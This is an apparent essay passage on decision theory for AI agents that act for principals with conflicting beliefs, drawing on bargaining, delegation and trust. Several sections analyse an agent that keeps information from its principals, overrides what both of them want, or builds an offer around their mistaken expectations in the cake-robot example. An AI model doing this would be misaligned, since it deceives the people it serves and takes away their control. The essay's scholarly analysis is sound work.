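Early information can destroy contracts that everyone wants. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that a community should pay nothing for a knowledgeable outsider to tell everyone at once which future state will occur. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this passage and objects that it contradicts common sense and experience.

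Suppose that Olga and Pete are farmers. Olga harvests 16 units in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and Pete does the reverse. Both think wet and dry years are equally likely, and each has a utility equal to the square root of what he or she gets. Before they know the weather, both prefer a contract to share the total harvest equally. If they learn the weather before signing, the farmer with the larger harvest has no reason to share.

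The last column of the table assumes that a forecast also lets the unlucky farmer save 3 units of the crop.

| Order of events | Expected utility of each if the forecast saves nothing | Expected utility of each if it saves 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, no forecast | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Forecast, then no contract | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| Contract, then forecast | 3.16 | 3.39 |

Hirshleifer's answer fits the middle column, where people can trade but cannot change what there is to trade. The forecast has no value there, and it does harm if it arrives before they trade. The common-sense answer fits the last column, where people can act on what they learn. Even then, the farmers do best if they sign their contract before hearing the forecast.

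The farmers' contract is insurance that benefits both of them under a belief they share, whereas Alice and Bob's contract is a bet that no shared belief could justify. An agent who keeps quiet until the principals have signed therefore protects the farmers from a real loss, but keeps Alice and Bob in a deal that both would reject if they knew what the agent knows.

### The test results in a sealed envelope

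Keeping quiet can also help people make better use of the evidence. Suppose the doctors Iris and Joel have an agent who holds the results of their three tests in a sealed envelope. If the agent opens it before they bargain, a veto will block any treatment that only two of the tests favour. If they first sign an agreement to follow the majority of the tests, they will use every result, which earns them 0.063 more on average. By deciding when to open the envelope, the agent chooses between what Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call interim and ex ante bargaining.

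The agent should decide when to reveal the results before looking at them. If Joel knew that the agent kept the envelope closed only when the results favoured A, he would infer from its silence that they did, and he would refuse to sign. If the agent always waited, he could infer nothing about the results from its silence.

Delay is easier to defend in the doctors' case than in the cake owners' case. Both doctors would approve if the agent explained in advance why it was keeping the envelope closed, and they would do better under the rule whichever treatment was right. Alice and Bob would also approve of the robot's silence, but only because each wrongly expects to win.

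### Knowledge that the agent cannot prove

Suppose the robot knows that red has a probability of 0.6 but has lost the log, and neither owner believes the robot. Suppose also that the doctors' agent has seen a confidential trial that makes A 75 per cent likely to be right, but is not allowed to show it to them. The doctors have no test results of their own. Iris still gives A a probability of 0.8, and Joel gives it 0.2.

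An agent could respond in at least four ways:

1. It can ignore what it knows and act on the principals' beliefs.
2. It can act on its own belief.
3. It can treat the principals' opinions as evidence and update its belief on them.
4. It can propose what it thinks best and let each principal veto the proposal.

The decision analyst Peter Morris developed the idea of treating an expert's opinion as data in the 1970s. Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown used a similar approach in 1979 to reconcile inconsistent probability judgements. The agent treats a stated probability like the reading of an instrument that may be inaccurate, and asks how often the expert gives that reading in each state:

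posterior odds on A = the agent's odds on A × P(opinions if A is right) / P(opinions if B is right).

The agent treats Iris's 0.8 as evidence to be weighed by her record, rather than entering it in the formula directly. Suppose she backs a treatment this strongly twice as often when the treatment is right as when it is wrong, Joel's record shows a ratio of five, and their errors are independent of each other and of the trial. The agent starts with odds of 3:1 on A, doubles them for Iris's opinion and divides them by five for Joel's, which gives 1.2:1, or a probability of about 0.55. Treatment A is then worth −0.36, so the agent keeps the existing treatment, although A was worth 0.25 at the agent's own probability of 0.75. If the two ratios were exchanged, the odds would be 7.5:1 and A would be worth 0.65.

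| What the agent acts on | Cake | Treatment | Sense in which the choice is efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals' beliefs | Colour decides | Existing | By each principal's own prior |
| Agent's own belief | Even split | A | By the agent's belief |
| Agent's belief after updating on their opinions | Even split | Existing | By the agent's posterior |
| Agent's own belief, with vetoes | Even split | Existing | By the agent's belief, among options that nobody vetoes |

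Acting on the principals' beliefs is the only one of these policies that guarantees ex ante Pareto efficiency. In the cake case, the other three lead to an even split, though both owners would prefer the bet. In the treatment case, choosing A also happens to be efficient by the doctors' priors, because no other option is better for Iris, but it leaves Joel expecting −1.4, far below his disagreement point.

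Unlike the linear and geometric pools, an agent that treats opinions as evidence can allow for overconfidence and for evidence that several people share. But the agent has to judge how reliable everyone is, and it may reach a conclusion that none of the principals accepts. The principals may also misstate their opinions to influence it. If Iris learns that the agent discounts her opinions, she has a reason to exaggerate and claim that she is 95 per cent sure.

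Vetoes guarantee that nobody does worse, by their own beliefs, than the disagreement point. They don't ensure that the group makes good use of what the agent knows, because a principal can block a good treatment as easily as a bad one.

### Overriding what both principals want

A robot that splits the cake evenly when both owners want to bet is being paternalistic. One defense is that it overrides a forecast rather than a preference. Alice wants cake, and at the true frequency the split gives her more utility than the bet. Her co-owner gains even more from the split.

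One objection is that the owners asked the robot to carry out their deal, not to judge it. Another is that they can't tell a robot that knows the frequency from one that is mistaken or lying. If the robot may override them on grounds that nobody can check, it could justify almost any decision. The case for overriding is therefore much weaker when the owners can't verify the robot's claim, even if the claim is right.

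Paternalism may also drive the principals away. Suppose each owner expects a separate robot to be worth 22, but it would be worth only 10. If the shared robot insists on an even split, worth 20 to each, the owners leave and get 10 each. Both would do better even with the original bet, which is worth 18 and 12 at the true frequency, than by leaving.

The robot can do better still by offering to let the colour decide with probability 2/7 and to split the cake evenly otherwise. Each owner mistakenly expects 20 + 2/7 × 7 = 22, which is just enough to stay, and at any lower probability both would leave. At the true frequency, Alice gets 19.4 on average and Bob gets 17.7. No other policy that both would accept gives them a higher total by the robot's forecast.

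### Bargaining over what an informed party reveals

People may also bargain over what an expert tells somebody else. *Information agreements* (Aköz and Samsonov, 2025) studies bargainers who must agree on what a decision-maker will learn, any of whom can veto the agreement. In its example, a voter wants to elect whichever of three parties has the best policy. The voter and the parties all assign probability 0.8 to the Centrist party being best, and 0.1 each to the Left and Right parties. The Left party's payoff is 3 if it wins, 1 if the Centrists win and 0 if the Right wins. The Right party's payoffs mirror these.

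If Left and Right can't agree on a joint campaign, competition between all the parties reveals which one is best, and that party wins. Left and Right then each expect 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1. They can do better by jointly promoting an expert who follows a known rule. If Left or Right is best, the expert endorses it. If the Centrists are best, the expert endorses Left and Right one time in eight each, and the Centrists otherwise.

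When the expert endorses Left, the probability that Left is best is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8/8) = 0.5, which is just enough for the voter to follow the endorsement. Left and Right now win with probability 0.2 each, and each expects 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. This agreement is also the Nash solution.

Their gain leaves the voter worse off. A fully informed voter would always elect the best party, but a voter who relies on the expert's endorsements does so only 80 per cent of the time, no more often than by ignoring the campaign and voting for the Centrists.

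Such a deal depends on who has a veto. The payoffs of Left and Right add up to 3 minus the probability of a Centrist victory, so both can gain only if the Centrists win less often. A Centrist party that cared only about winning would therefore veto any agreement that helped both other parties. More generally, Aköz and Samsonov show that the parties cannot all gain from hiding information if some weighted sum of their payoffs is the same whatever the decision-maker does.

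Alice and Bob would also vote to keep the robot's log secret, but they would be hiding the truth from themselves. They start from different priors, while Aköz and Samsonov assume a common one. The election still suggests a useful safeguard, which is to let whoever would be harmed by an agent's silence veto it.

### How much trust does delegation need?

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may want something different from its principals. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should let such an agent decide. Their model includes the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the range of decision problems it can access.

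A theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues implies that a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent with the same values and reach only if she totally trusts the agent. She totally trusts the agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too. If their values may differ, delegating everything also requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal prefers one act to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

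Delegating a particular kind of decision can require much less, but good information alone isn't enough. In one of their examples, a woman may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she expects 2. An adviser can first look into another box and so rule out one of the three amounts. If he shared her values, delegating to him would raise her expected payoff to 2.33. But he either overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. When he overvalues it, he always opens the box, so she still expects 2. When he undervalues it, he leaves the box closed too often, and she expects only 1.83. Delegating gives her 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

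This conclusion can reverse when the agent has access to more options. In another example, a woman can get 0.67 on average from three boxes if she chooses well. An adviser with the same beliefs has access to those three and two better ones, and can get 1.9 on average from the five. She should hire him even if he charges 1, which would leave her 0.9.

Iris and Joel can benefit from the confidential trial through limited delegation. Suppose both accept that the agent recommends the right treatment 75 per cent of the time, whichever treatment that is. If they promise in advance to follow its recommendation, they gain on average 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 in either state. Each also expects the agent to recommend the treatment he or she favours with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. This works without either of them seeing the trial, as long as both agree that the agent is right more than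 two thirds of the time.

Suppose there is a chance *m* that the agent secretly favours A and will always recommend it. Joel expects 0.25 − 1.65*m* from the promise, so he will sign only if he thinks *m* is below about 15 per cent. Iris will sign whatever *m* is, because she already thinks A is the better choice. The agent therefore needs the trust of the principal who would suffer from its suspected bias.

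If only one principal trusts the robot, the other can end up worse off. Suppose Alice believes the robot when it puts red at 0.6, while Bob stays at 0.1. In the Nash solution, Alice gets the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, the robot splits the cake with probability 3/8 and otherwise gives it all to Bob. By their own beliefs, Alice expects 21 and Bob expects 23.6. At the true frequency, Bob averages 10.5, less than the 12 he would have averaged if the robot had said nothing.

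### Agreeing on an estimator

Principals who don't trust the agent could let an outside expert estimate the probabilities. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, asks how states or AI systems that might otherwise go to war could agree on such an estimate without "a regress of bargaining problems". If each side knows which experts favour it, they will bargain over the choice of expert, and then perhaps over who should choose.

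He describes two countries that dispute a territory neither can divide. If both trusted a war simulator, they could run it once to decide who gets the territory instead of fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. The first thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 50 to it. The second thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, so war is worth 40 to it. Both would accept any simulator that gives the first country a 50 to 60 per cent chance of winning. But the first wants that chance set at 60 per cent and the second wants it set at 50, so they would still have to bargain over the setting.

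If war costs each country only 10, it is worth 60 to the first and 50 to the second. Neither will accept less from the simulator, but the total payoff from a fair run is only 100, so no setting satisfies both. A simulator can therefore replace a war only if the countries' combined overconfidence is small compared with the cost of fighting.

Better data may not settle which estimator is right, as in Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's example of capital punishment. But when the agent will make many observations, the principals can agree on a test instead of an expert. Easley and colleagues designed a similar device for investors, who follow a Bayesian forecast but switch to a more flexible learning method if the forecast falls too far behind it. The cake's owners could sign a clause under which the robot drops both their forecasts if between 25 and 75 of the first 100 readings are red. It would then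 use the observed frequency as a shared forecast, with equal weights. Each owner thinks the chance of this is less than 1 in 10,000, so each expects to lose almost nothing by signing. If red appears 60 per cent of the time, the clause will almost certainly take effect. The owners only have to trust the robot's count of the readings, not its forecast. The two countries have no such test, because they would have to choose a simulator before the only war that could show whether it was right.
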